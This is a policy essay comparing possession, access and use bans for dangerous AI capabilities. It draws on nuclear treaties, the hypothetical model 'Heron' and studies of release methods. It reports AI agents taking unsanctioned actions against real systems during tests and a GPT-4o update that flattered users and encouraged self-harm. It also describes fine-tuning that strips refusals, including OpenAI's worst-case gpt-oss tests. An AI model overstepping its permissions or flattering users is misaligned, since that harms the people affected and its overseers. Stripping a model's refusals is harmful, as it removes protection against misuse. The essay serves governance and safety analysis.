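# Banning access to dangerous AI capabilities: rules on supply, between possession bans and use bans

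## Holding, supplying and using a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that would materially help someone cause severe harm, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking infrastructure. An access ban forbids the holder of such a capability to make it available to others, but leaves holding it lawful. It falls between two more familiar rules: a possession ban, which forbids anyone to develop or hold the capability, whatever they intend to do with it, and a use ban, which forbids only the harmful acts people commit with it. In the case of a poison, a possession ban would forbid owning it, an access ban would forbid selling it, and a use ban would forbid poisoning someone.

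Governments have so far mostly chosen use bans. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts 127 prohibitions in the laws, guidelines, strategies and bills it examines. Ninety target a use, 24 target something a system can do, and 13 target a harmful result. None deals with offensive cyber capability. The count covers only civilian rules and leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models.

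### Weights, access and safeguards

A large AI model is a file of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights until the model performs its tasks well. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them has the working model and can copy it like any other file.

Most people who use a model have hosted access. The model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests and get answers back, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. Some providers also sell fine-tuning access, where the provider trains the hosted model further on examples the customer supplies. The customer can then use the modified model but still does not get its weights. Open release means publishing the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

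Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. They combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

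Open release weakens this protection much further. Filters and account monitoring run on the provider's servers, so they do not cover downloaded copies. The copies keep the model's trained refusals, but a downloader can remove these with further training. According to CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already hosts thousands of versions with every guardrail deliberately removed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for regulating such models, also notes that once released "they cannot be recalled".

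### One model under three bans

Suppose a company trains a general model called Heron. Heron writes software, translates and tutors schoolchildren. It can also break into a water utility's control system with no human help, although nobody knows this when training ends in March. Company testers discover it in April. In June the company opens hosted access to the public, with safeguards, and in September it publishes the weights. In November a criminal group that downloaded Heron shuts off a city's water.

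| Event | Possession ban | Access ban | Use ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: training ends | Company in breach, without knowing it | No breach | No breach |
| April: testers find the skill | Company in breach, and now knows it | No breach | No breach |
| June: hosted access opens | Company still in breach | Company in breach if the rule covers guarded access | No breach |
| September: weights go online | Every downloader in breach as well | Company in breach | No breach |
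| November: the water goes off | Group in breach since its download | Company's breach is two months old | Group in breach |

Under the possession ban, the company breaks the rule in March, before Heron has hurt anyone and before any outsider can access it. Under the access ban, the company breaks the rule in June or September. No harm has happened yet, but after September the company can no longer prevent it. Under the use ban, only the criminals break the rule, not the company, and the city has already lost its water when they do.

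Many legal systems also punish attempts and preparation, which softens that last result a little. But the police then have to find the plotters among everyone who has a copy. Schwab and colleagues make the general point that a regulator can test a capability before release, but can enforce a rule on uses or outcomes only after misconduct or harm.

A possession ban and a use ban differ in who has to obey them. If everyone obeyed a use ban, nobody would deliberately attack anything with Heron, and the water would stay on. But that requires everyone with access to obey, and the people the ban most needs to restrain have already decided to break the law. A possession ban, at least before copies get out, depends on the obedience of the few organisations able to train a model like Heron. An access ban also falls on those few organisations, which is much of its appeal.

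Some harms can also occur without any supply. Company staff could use Heron against a rival. Thieves could copy the weights, though whether a careless company has then "supplied" them depends on how lawmakers word the rule. Heron could also do damage by itself while its developer is testing it. In July 2026, as Schwab and colleagues recount, the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. A possession ban that the developers obeyed would have prevented these events, but a ban on supplying the models to the public would not have, because the testers already had them.

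### Why possession is hard to define for AI

The United Kingdom has already passed a possession ban for some AI tools. A section of its Crime and Policing Act 2026, headed *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to possess or supply a thing "made or adapted" for creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The official text still marked the section as prospective, so courts have yet to show how it works. The drafting makes sense because adapting an image model for this purpose leaves evidence of the purpose in the tool.

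Heron has no such purpose. Its makers wanted a model that programs well, and such a model can find the flaws in other people's software. A law based on a model's purpose would not cover Heron. One based on its abilities would, but it would also cover models that utilities would like to run against their own systems to find the holes before a criminal does. The company cannot surrender Heron's hacking ability and keep its tutoring ability, since both come from the same weights. Schwab and colleagues note that every system built on a model inherits the abilities fixed in its training, and that no single application makes those abilities visible. A firm whose homework helper runs on a downloaded copy of Heron possesses a cyberweapon in the same sense that Heron's developer does.

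Between March and April, the company held a dangerous capability without knowing it. Predicting capabilities before training would prevent this, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict before training what a new AI will be able to do. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report also calls new capabilities unpredictable, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. If a legislature punished possession regardless of knowledge, companies would risk breaking the law whenever they trained a large model. Punishing only knowing possession would give the company a good reason to cancel the April tests, since they could reveal the capability.

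One response is to reverse the burden of proof. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, produced through meetings between scientists from China and the West, would require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the agreed limits. Developers would no longer benefit from not testing for dangerous capabilities, but proving that a system lacks one would still be difficult. A tester who gets Heron to break into a replica of a water plant has shown that it has the capability. If the tester fails, a more skilful one may still succeed next month.

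A possession ban is harder to verify for an AI model than for older weapons because a model is so easy to copy. The body that verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks, a figure that campaigners for AI prohibitions like to cite. Inspectors can weigh a chemical stockpile and watch it burn. If the company deletes Heron in front of an inspector, the inspector can confirm only that one copy is gone. After September, a strict possession ban would also make offenders of every student and hobbyist who downloaded the file, most of whom wanted help with their code.

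### Where current proposals draw the line

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a halt to the race towards superintelligence, avoid much of this by prohibiting an earlier act. Their draft treaty belongs with the possession bans, but it forbids making a model above a certain size, measured by the number of elementary calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train it. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they chose computation because inspectors can count it.

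The draft prohibits any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. For models that exist before the treaty, the draft prohibits further training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP but allows people to run them. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, and developers had published the weights of many of them for anyone to copy, so the drafters judged that stopping their use was infeasible.

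A limit on computation depends on control of the machines, so the draft also confines large groups of AI chips to monitored facilities. The largest group allowed elsewhere is the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the draft's assumptions, such a group performs roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. Somebody with a hidden cluster of that size could therefore reach the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10<sup>24</sup>.

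If Heron's training needed more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the company would have broken the rule before March, and no court would have to decide what Heron can do to a water utility. But the rule would also forbid a harmless model trained with as much computation. The limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The limit would also become less effective over time. The draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today would fit under the limit in a little over two years. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though it describes this as "normally a bad idea".

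The Global Call for AI Red Lines takes a much looser approach. The campaign was launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with Nobel laureates and former heads of state among its supporters. It asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its FAQ gives examples, including a ban on "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", but the campaign does not endorse any particular prohibition. CoinGeek, a trade publication, reported nearly the same wording when the campaign began, so this example dates from the launch.

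Read literally, this is an access ban. It does not forbid a company to build or keep Heron. The campaign lists the example under "AI behaviors", meaning what systems can do, although releasing a model is something that people do. The ban's scope also depends heavily on what "uncontrolled" means. Publishing Heron's weights in September would surely qualify. Opening guarded hosted access in June might or might not, and the campaign leaves such definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

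The campaign's other examples of red lines apply at different stages. It suggests prohibiting the *development* of systems that nobody can shut down once they escape human control, the *deployment* of systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction, and the *use* of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. It also cites OpenAI's own safety framework, under which the company would halt further development of a model with a critical level of cyber-offence ability until it had specified adequate safeguards.

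Part of the confusion comes from how people in this field classify their proposals. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) uses the categories of unacceptable applications, capabilities and behaviours. Schwab and colleagues sort by use, capability and outcome. Both schemes describe what is wrong with a system or its effects, and neither has a separate category for supplying the system to others. A rule against possessing Heron and a rule against publishing it would both count as capability prohibitions, though they bind the company at different times and leave it free to do very different things.

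Those freedoms matter when lawmakers turn out to be wrong. The French Center for AI Safety, which helps to run the Global Call, concedes in its research agenda *AI Red Lines* that some prohibitions could do more harm than good. *AI Red Lines* gives the example of GPT-2, a language model whose weights OpenAI was afraid to publish in 2019, and judges that a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been an error. OpenAI only withheld GPT-2's weights, and it reversed that decision within the year. A law against building GPT-3 would have been harder to correct, because nobody would have had the model that showed the fear was excessive.

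An access ban, which prohibits supplying Heron but not holding it, keeps that chance of correction and lets the company use Heron to repair the water utility's software before anyone attacks it. The drawback is that Heron still exists, so thieves can steal it from the company, and the company itself may behave badly.

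## Arms treaties that forbid transfer

The closest precedent for an access ban is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. It works as an access ban for five states, which may keep their nuclear weapons but may not transfer them to anyone, and as a possession ban for its other 186 members.

The five nuclear-weapon states are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), forbids them to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over such weapons, "to any recipient whatsoever", including allies, companies and one another. This ban applies whatever the recipient's intentions. The five also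 may not help or encourage a state without nuclear weapons to make or acquire them.

Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive them or control over them, not to make them, and not to seek help in making them. A forbidden transfer between members would therefore require both governments to break the treaty. Article III bars members from supplying these states with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed for processing it, unless the material is subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

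### Weapons abroad under American guard

States have argued for decades about whether nuclear sharing in NATO, the American-led military alliance, breaks these rules. The first American nuclear weapons reached Europe in September 1954 for the alliance's defence. Under stockpile arrangements that American commanders proposed in 1957, the United States kept custody of the weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). It now keeps bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel guard them in peacetime, and allied aircrews train to drop them in a war if the American president releases them. *Enhanced NATO nuclear sharing will lead to higher proliferation risks* (Guo, 2026), a hostile column for China's state news agency, cites reports that American warheads returned to Britain in 2025 after a 17-year absence.

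According to NATO (2024), this is lawful because the United States "retains full custody and control" and so transfers nothing. The American government had made this argument in written answers to its allies' questions, which it also gave to the Soviet Union on 28 April 1967. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) reprints the answers. The United States interpreted "nuclear weapons" to mean bombs and warheads, so allies could own the aircraft that carry them. It also argued that stationing bombs on allied soil involves no transfer until a decision to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling".

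Opponents of nuclear sharing read the same words differently. In one ordinary sense of the word, a bomb moved from the United States to Germany has been transferred, whoever controls it. Allied governments also help make nuclear policy in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which arguably gives them a share of control. At the treaty's 2022 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, called sharing a clear violation. Russia made the same accusation, then began stationing its own weapons in Belarus in 2023 and cited the American example as justification.

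Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, applies the standard rules of treaty interpretation to both readings and concludes that the text does not settle which is correct. Dictionaries define "transfer" both as conveying something from one place to another, which would cover stationing, and as making over possession or control, which would not. Article I also mentions control separately. This could mean that "transfer" refers to something else, which would help the critics, or that the drafters added control simply to cover cases where nothing moves.

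Her one firm conclusion, which goes against NATO, is that the treaty does not lapse in wartime. Article X requires a state to give three months' notice before leaving, and in 1985 the members agreed that Articles I and II serve to prevent proliferation "under any circumstances". Handing the bombs to allied pilots during a war would therefore be a breach, although the arrangement exists to make that possible.

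The treaty's wording was deliberately vague. American and Soviet negotiators drafted most of it in New York in September 1966, and Hood finds that the Americans looked for phrases that both Moscow and NATO could accept. Alberque, who worked at NATO when he wrote his study, argues that both superpowers intended nuclear sharing to continue. Pacific Forum (2025) relies on his research to reject more recent Chinese complaints. There is good evidence that the two governments accepted sharing, since the Soviets received the American answers in 1967 and did not object. The evidence that other states accepted it is much weaker. The United States published its interpretation eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed, and a Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing of it. NATO also claims that all parties to the treaty long accepted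 sharing, but Hood's survey of the review conferences found objections from Peru and Sri Lanka as early as 1985.

### From custody to hosted access

The company in the earlier example is in roughly the American position when it opens hosted access to Heron in June, because its customers benefit from a model they never hold. A ban only on the "transfer" of a dangerous model would probably not cover this, but a ban on transferring control might, depending on what control means.

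During the NPT talks, a British delegate defined proliferation narrowly, as a state acquiring "its own independent capability to fire nuclear weapons" without a nuclear-weapon state's agreement at the time. Heron can refuse a hosted customer's request or close the account, so its hosted customers lack this kind of independence, but the people who download the weights in September have it.

This test is too lenient on the company, though. An American bomb does nothing for the country that hosts it until the president decides to release it. Heron's servers answer huge numbers of requests automatically, without a person deciding on each one. If a request gets past the safeguards, the customer gets the dangerous help at once, even though the weights have not moved. This is more like dropping a bomb wherever an ally asks than lending the ally one. The NPT does not forbid that, because Article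 I restricts handing over weapons and control of them, and the United States can still promise to fire its own weapons in an ally's defence. A drafter who wanted to cover hosted access would also have to forbid exercising the capability on someone else's behalf.

The NPT contains one provision for a service of this kind. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The treaty also forbids transferring devices for this purpose because, as the United States explained in its 1967 answers, they can serve as weapons. Article V instead offered other states the benefits of peaceful explosions, at a price that excluded the cost of research, while the nuclear-weapon state kept the device.

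No state ever bought a harbour this way, and the idea died out. But it was a reasonable answer to a dual-use technology, and it resembles hosted access more closely than NATO sharing does. Hosted access is harder to supervise, though. Article V called for international observation of each project, and observers can tell the digging of a harbour from an attack. A request for Heron to find the flaws in a pump controller may look the same whether it comes from the utility's engineer or from a saboteur.

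### Where nobody may hold the weapon

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 repeats the NPT's language, forbidding transfer "to any recipient whatsoever". But Article I already forbids every member to develop, stockpile or keep biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids members to hold chemical weapons or transfer them to anyone in a single sentence of Article I.

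Here the transfer ban backs up a possession ban. A government that ships nerve-gas shells abroad was already in breach because it had them. The transfer clauses mostly matter in marginal cases. Together with the accompanying bans on assistance, they cover a government that brokers a deal or sends engineers without ever holding a weapon itself. They also leave no room for an argument like the one over NATO, because a chemical stockpile on an ally's territory is illegal whoever guards it.

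The biological convention bans only germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine and send a sample to another laboratory. The chemical convention makes a similar exception. These rules are workable because a few grams suit research and a tonne does not. A limit on quantity would not help with Heron, because a single copy can both tutor schoolchildren and attack a water utility.

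### Companies and guilty knowledge

All these treaties bind states, but Heron belongs to a company. The UN Security Council addressed a similar gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, adopted under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind every member state. The resolution forbids states to support private groups or individuals who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires each state to pass and enforce laws against private manufacture, possession and transfer of such weapons, and to control related materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export rules. The resolution bound even India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT.

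An AI access ban by treaty would need the same two steps. Governments would promise each other to regulate their own companies, and each would then pass the laws to do so. The ban would have to differ from Resolution 1540 on possession, because the resolution bars private ownership of nuclear weapons, whereas an access ban would let the company that built Heron keep it.

In that respect the company is more like an ordinary arms manufacturer. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers conventional weapons, from rifles to warships, which states may lawfully own and sell. Under Article 6, a government must not authorise a transfer that would break a Security Council embargo or its other treaty obligations. It must also refuse if it "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, Article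 7 requires the government to assess the risks first. The treaty does not apply when a state moves weapons abroad for its own use and keeps ownership of them, which resolves the stationing question for conventional arms.

The knowledge test is designed for transfers to a buyer, so it could work for hosted access, where a customer has an account and may reveal his purpose, for example by asking Heron about one particular city's control system. It works badly for open release. When the company publishes the weights, it can be nearly certain that somebody will misuse them, but it does not know who, and its lawyers would argue that near-certainty is not knowledge of any particular crime. Like a ban on knowing possession, the test also favours a company that avoids finding out. A duty to assess the risk, as in Article 7, is the better model because a company could breach it just by failing to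 investigate.

### The Khan network

The best-known failure of these rules involved Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who stole designs for gas centrifuges in the 1970s while working for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. These fast-spinning machines concentrate the form of uranium a bomb needs, and Pakistan built its weapons programme around them. From the late 1980s, Khan and a circle of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made parts, and traders in Dubai shipped them on.

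Article I could not stop this. Pakistan had not joined the treaty, and the article restricts supply only by the five nuclear-weapon states. Malaysia was a member but did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010. Libya had promised under Article II not to seek help in making a bomb, but sought it anyway.

American and British intelligence services spent years infiltrating the network. In October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to divert to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its programme that December and handed over its papers, including drawings of a warhead. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 less than three months later.

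The trade had lasted for well over a decade when spying, a seized cargo and a customer who began cooperating exposed it. IAEA inspectors did much to trace the network afterwards, but their routine work was to check sites that governments had declared, and those declarations did not cover a private supply chain running through several countries.

The network's designs were harder to control than its cargo, because many were stored as computer files. Swiss investigators found plans for nuclear weapons among the files of the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government destroyed the files, then announced in 2009 that copies had turned up in the federal prosecutor's archive. Nobody can say with confidence who else has them. The damage was limited because building a bomb takes much more than a centrifuge design. Libya bought drawings and parts for years but never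 had a working enrichment plant.

### The price of the bargain

States that gave up nuclear weapons wanted something in return. Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice has read this as a duty to bring the negotiations to a conclusion, not merely to hold them. Hood argues that Article VI is therefore a better basis for opposing nuclear sharing than Articles I and II, since states that had been moving towards disarmament would have ended the practice long ago.

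The nuclear states have not moved very far toward disarmament. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). During the original talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, India argued that the treaty must not divide countries into nuclear states, their allies, and everyone else. India never joined and later built its own bomb.

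The complaint about inequality has persisted. In May 2026 the third review conference in a row ended without agreement. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the final draft no longer included language on nuclear sharing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would keep their commitments if they neglected their own. Other disputes also divided the conference. The United States blamed Iran for the failure, and states quarrelled over Ukraine.

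The treaty has lasted despite much resentment. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Alberque credits much of this restraint to the NPT. American protection surely helped too, and he describes nuclear sharing as partly a way to dissuade West Germany from building a bomb. Sharing, which many members regard as a loophole, may thus have kept some countries in the treaty that would otherwise have built weapons. Guarded access to a dangerous AI model could similarly dissuade governments from training their own, though it would draw the same complaint about who gets access.

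### Bombs and files

These rules work largely because weapons are physical objects. A state that gives away a bomb has one fewer, which is a reason to be careful, and a state that stations bombs abroad can bring them home. A company that publishes Heron keeps its own copy and cannot recall the others. Customs officers can inspect a shipping container, but they have nothing to inspect when someone downloads a file. The IAEA can also track uranium, which a bomb-maker needs however good the design is. Heron requires no such step from design to weapon, because the file is already the working model.

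Notice periods for withdrawal also work differently under an access ban. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months' notice for leaving an agreement that caps the computing power used in training, partly because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time. The other members could use those months to catch up. Under an access ban, however, a departing state could let its companies publish their models' weights on the day its notice ran out. The ban would therefore need a clause that kept models built under the treaty off the open market even after their makers' governments had left.

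The treaties' legal wording is easier to adapt to AI. Lawmakers could forbid indirect supply and assistance in much the same terms as the NPT, treat control of a system separately from the system itself, and require governments to legislate for companies, as Resolution 1540 does. They should define control, though, even if a vague term would win more signatures, because otherwise it would be unclear whether providing hosted access counts as transferring control.

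Article II's duty not to receive carries over to AI only in part. It makes sense for a foreign government or a business customer that negotiates for a dangerous model. But if it covered everyone who downloaded Heron in September, including students and hobbyists, the access ban would become a possession ban. After an open release, an access ban can therefore sensibly punish only the company. With hosted access, a regulator can still order the company to stop supplying Heron, because each answer is a new act of supply.

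## What each kind of access hands over

In the Heron example, the company has so far supplied the model through guarded hosted access in June and open release in September. It could also host Heron with the safeguards off, let customers train it further, or send the weights to a single partner under contract. Whoever drafts an access ban has to decide which of these it covers, based on how much the recipient gains and how much control the company keeps.

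### Lending the tool without the file

AI researchers used to argue mainly about which models and code to publish. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) described another option, in which a developer lets people use a model as a tool without giving them the file. Shevlane called this structured access and compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

He doubted that developers could get the same result by publishing only part of a system. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that they feared would write offensive things. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the full model, and the rest could not use it at all.

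Under structured access, the developer controls who uses the model and for what, and prevents users from altering or reproducing it. Limits on use do little without that protection, because a user who can retrain the model can remove its restrictions. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API. OpenAI required users to get approval, classed some applications as safe and others as forbidden, judged the rest case by case, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

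*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges releases from 2018 to 2022 on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Developers of fully open models publish the training data and other components as well as the weights. More open releases make a model easier for outsiders to study but harder for its developer to control.

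The steps on this scale differ greatly in size, though. Moving from a chat page to an API gives users more room to experiment, but a download gives them the model itself. Full openness also helps people who want to reproduce the model, but someone who only wants to run or alter Heron can do so with the weights and ordinary software.

American officials have since considered regulating these levels separately. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of policy options from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, includes limits on API access as well as bans on publishing weights. One option would set separate rules for who may query a model, who may fine-tune it and who may build it into other products.

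### Hosted access, guarded and unguarded

With guarded hosted access, a customer can send Heron requests and use whatever answers get past the safeguards. The company can see every request, limit how many the customer sends and close the account. It can also repair the model for everyone at once. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) use this episode in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* to show that a developer who publishes weights loses the ability to repair the model for everyone.

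The company can read what a customer asks, but it still can't see what the customer does with the answer. If another firm builds an app on Heron, the company may know nothing about the app's users. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that providers of closed models have a narrow view of how people actually use them. They are right, though they have some interest in pointing this out, because they wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights.

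If the company switches the safeguards off, Heron will answer any request, including one for how to break into a water utility's control system. The request still passes through the company's servers, so the company can read it and close the account. The company may have honest reasons to supply such a version. A utility's security team, for example, may need to try real attacks on its own pumps, and schemes for vetting users exist partly for customers like this.

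But if Heron writes an attack on Monday and somebody reads the log on Tuesday, closing the account prevents only later attacks. While the account is open, a customer with unguarded access can do nearly as much harm as someone who holds the weights. Hosting lets the company intervene, but the public is safer only if it does. Whether a query from abroad also counts as an export is a separate legal question.

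### Why fine-tuning lies between querying and holding

A customer who fine-tunes Heron changes the model itself. A hospital might train it on old discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style.

This training can weaken Heron's refusals, but the company's filters and account monitoring keep working. Someone with the weights can remove all of these safeguards, while a customer who only sends queries cannot change any of them.

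The risk is well established. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers in several studies weakened a model's safeguards through commercial fine-tuning services, so they didn't need the weights. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that common, harmless training data can also erode a model's refusals, so the hospital could make Heron less guarded by accident.

The company takes on this risk but learns more about a fine-tuning customer than about an ordinary one, because it receives the training examples as well as the requests. It can also delete the modified version. Shevlane suggested that developers vet each proposed modification. If harmless examples can do damage, the company would need to read the examples and also test the modified model before the customer uses it.

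### Handing over the weights

Suppose the company sends Heron's weights to a defence contractor, which promises to keep them on one locked machine. The contractor can now run Heron, alter it and copy it. The company sees only what the contractor chooses to report. It can demand the weights back under the contract, but it cannot confirm that no copies remain.

Solaiman judged that restricting downloads to approved people was an unreliable technical control, because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot see them do it. She thought the restriction still created some barrier. Weights can also leak before their planned release. In 2022 Stability AI offered hosted access to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

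*Beyond the Binary* nevertheless recommends letting approved researchers download the weights of some powerful models. They would need credentials and would have to follow security rules like those of UK Biobank, a medical research database. For research that doesn't need the weights, it proposes closed test environments instead. Developers can also encrypt weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key, which in theory would let them cancel a recipient's access. Shevlane expected such methods to be less secure than keeping the model on the developer's servers.

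A private transfer at least leaves a known recipient, whom a regulator can inspect and a court can punish. After an open release, nobody has a full list of recipients. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025, and Casper and colleagues report more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If OpenAI found a serious fault in the model, it could publish a corrected version, but users would have to choose to install it. Licence terms do not help much either. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, and *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway.

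Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional for this reason. They add that the largest models need so much computing power that the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This is somewhat reassuring, but a group with money can rent the computers.

The same lack of outside control is also why people value open release. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can study the model's inner workings in ways an API does not allow.

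| Form of supply | What the recipient can do | What the provider can still see | Whether the provider can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with safeguards | Use the answers that get past the safeguards | Requests and answers, but little of what follows | Yes, for future requests |
| Hosted access without safeguards | Get any help the model can give, within usage limits | Requests and answers, but little of what follows | Yes, for future requests, which may be too late |
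| Fine-tuning access | Change the model's behaviour and query the changed version | Training examples, requests and answers | Yes, by deleting the changed version |
| Private transfer of weights | Run, alter and copy the model | Only what the recipient reports | On paper, but nobody can confirm that all copies are gone |
| Open release | Run, alter and copy the model, whoever the recipient is | Little beyond download counts | No |

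### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Open release would hand over less if developers could build safeguards that survive release. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested what a determined adversary could turn the model into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the adversary had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, and could train an existing model further but could not build one as good from scratch.

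The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to do as well as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared these with other companies' open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High" in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

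The biology version improved a good deal, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an open Chinese model. The hacking version hardly improved. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

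According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the maliciously trained versions did not reach the High capability level. OpenAI then published the model.

Running this test before release was good practice, but the result gives little support to the safeguards. The refusals disappeared, and the release was tolerable because the model was not very capable. A company with a model as strong as Heron could run the same test and get a much worse result. OpenAI was also judging its own product. It argued partly that other open models were already about as capable. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison alone, since a series of releases could each add a little capability and together reach a dangerous level.

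They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker who holds the weights can make that many attempts unseen, for example while searching published software for flaws, but a hosted customer's attempts would all appear in the provider's log.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can also try to prevent the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text. For others, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

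The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did far worse on biology questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and in one test format they scored no better than chance. The researchers then trained them on about 300 million tokens of the missing material over 10,000 steps, and the models were still resistant to relearning it. Safeguards added after the main training had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training.

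But a filtered model can still use information it reads. The models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the relevant passage. An added safeguard made them answer less well, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone equipped to run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get. The research set they used, together with its companion sets and tests, had cost its makers over $200,000.

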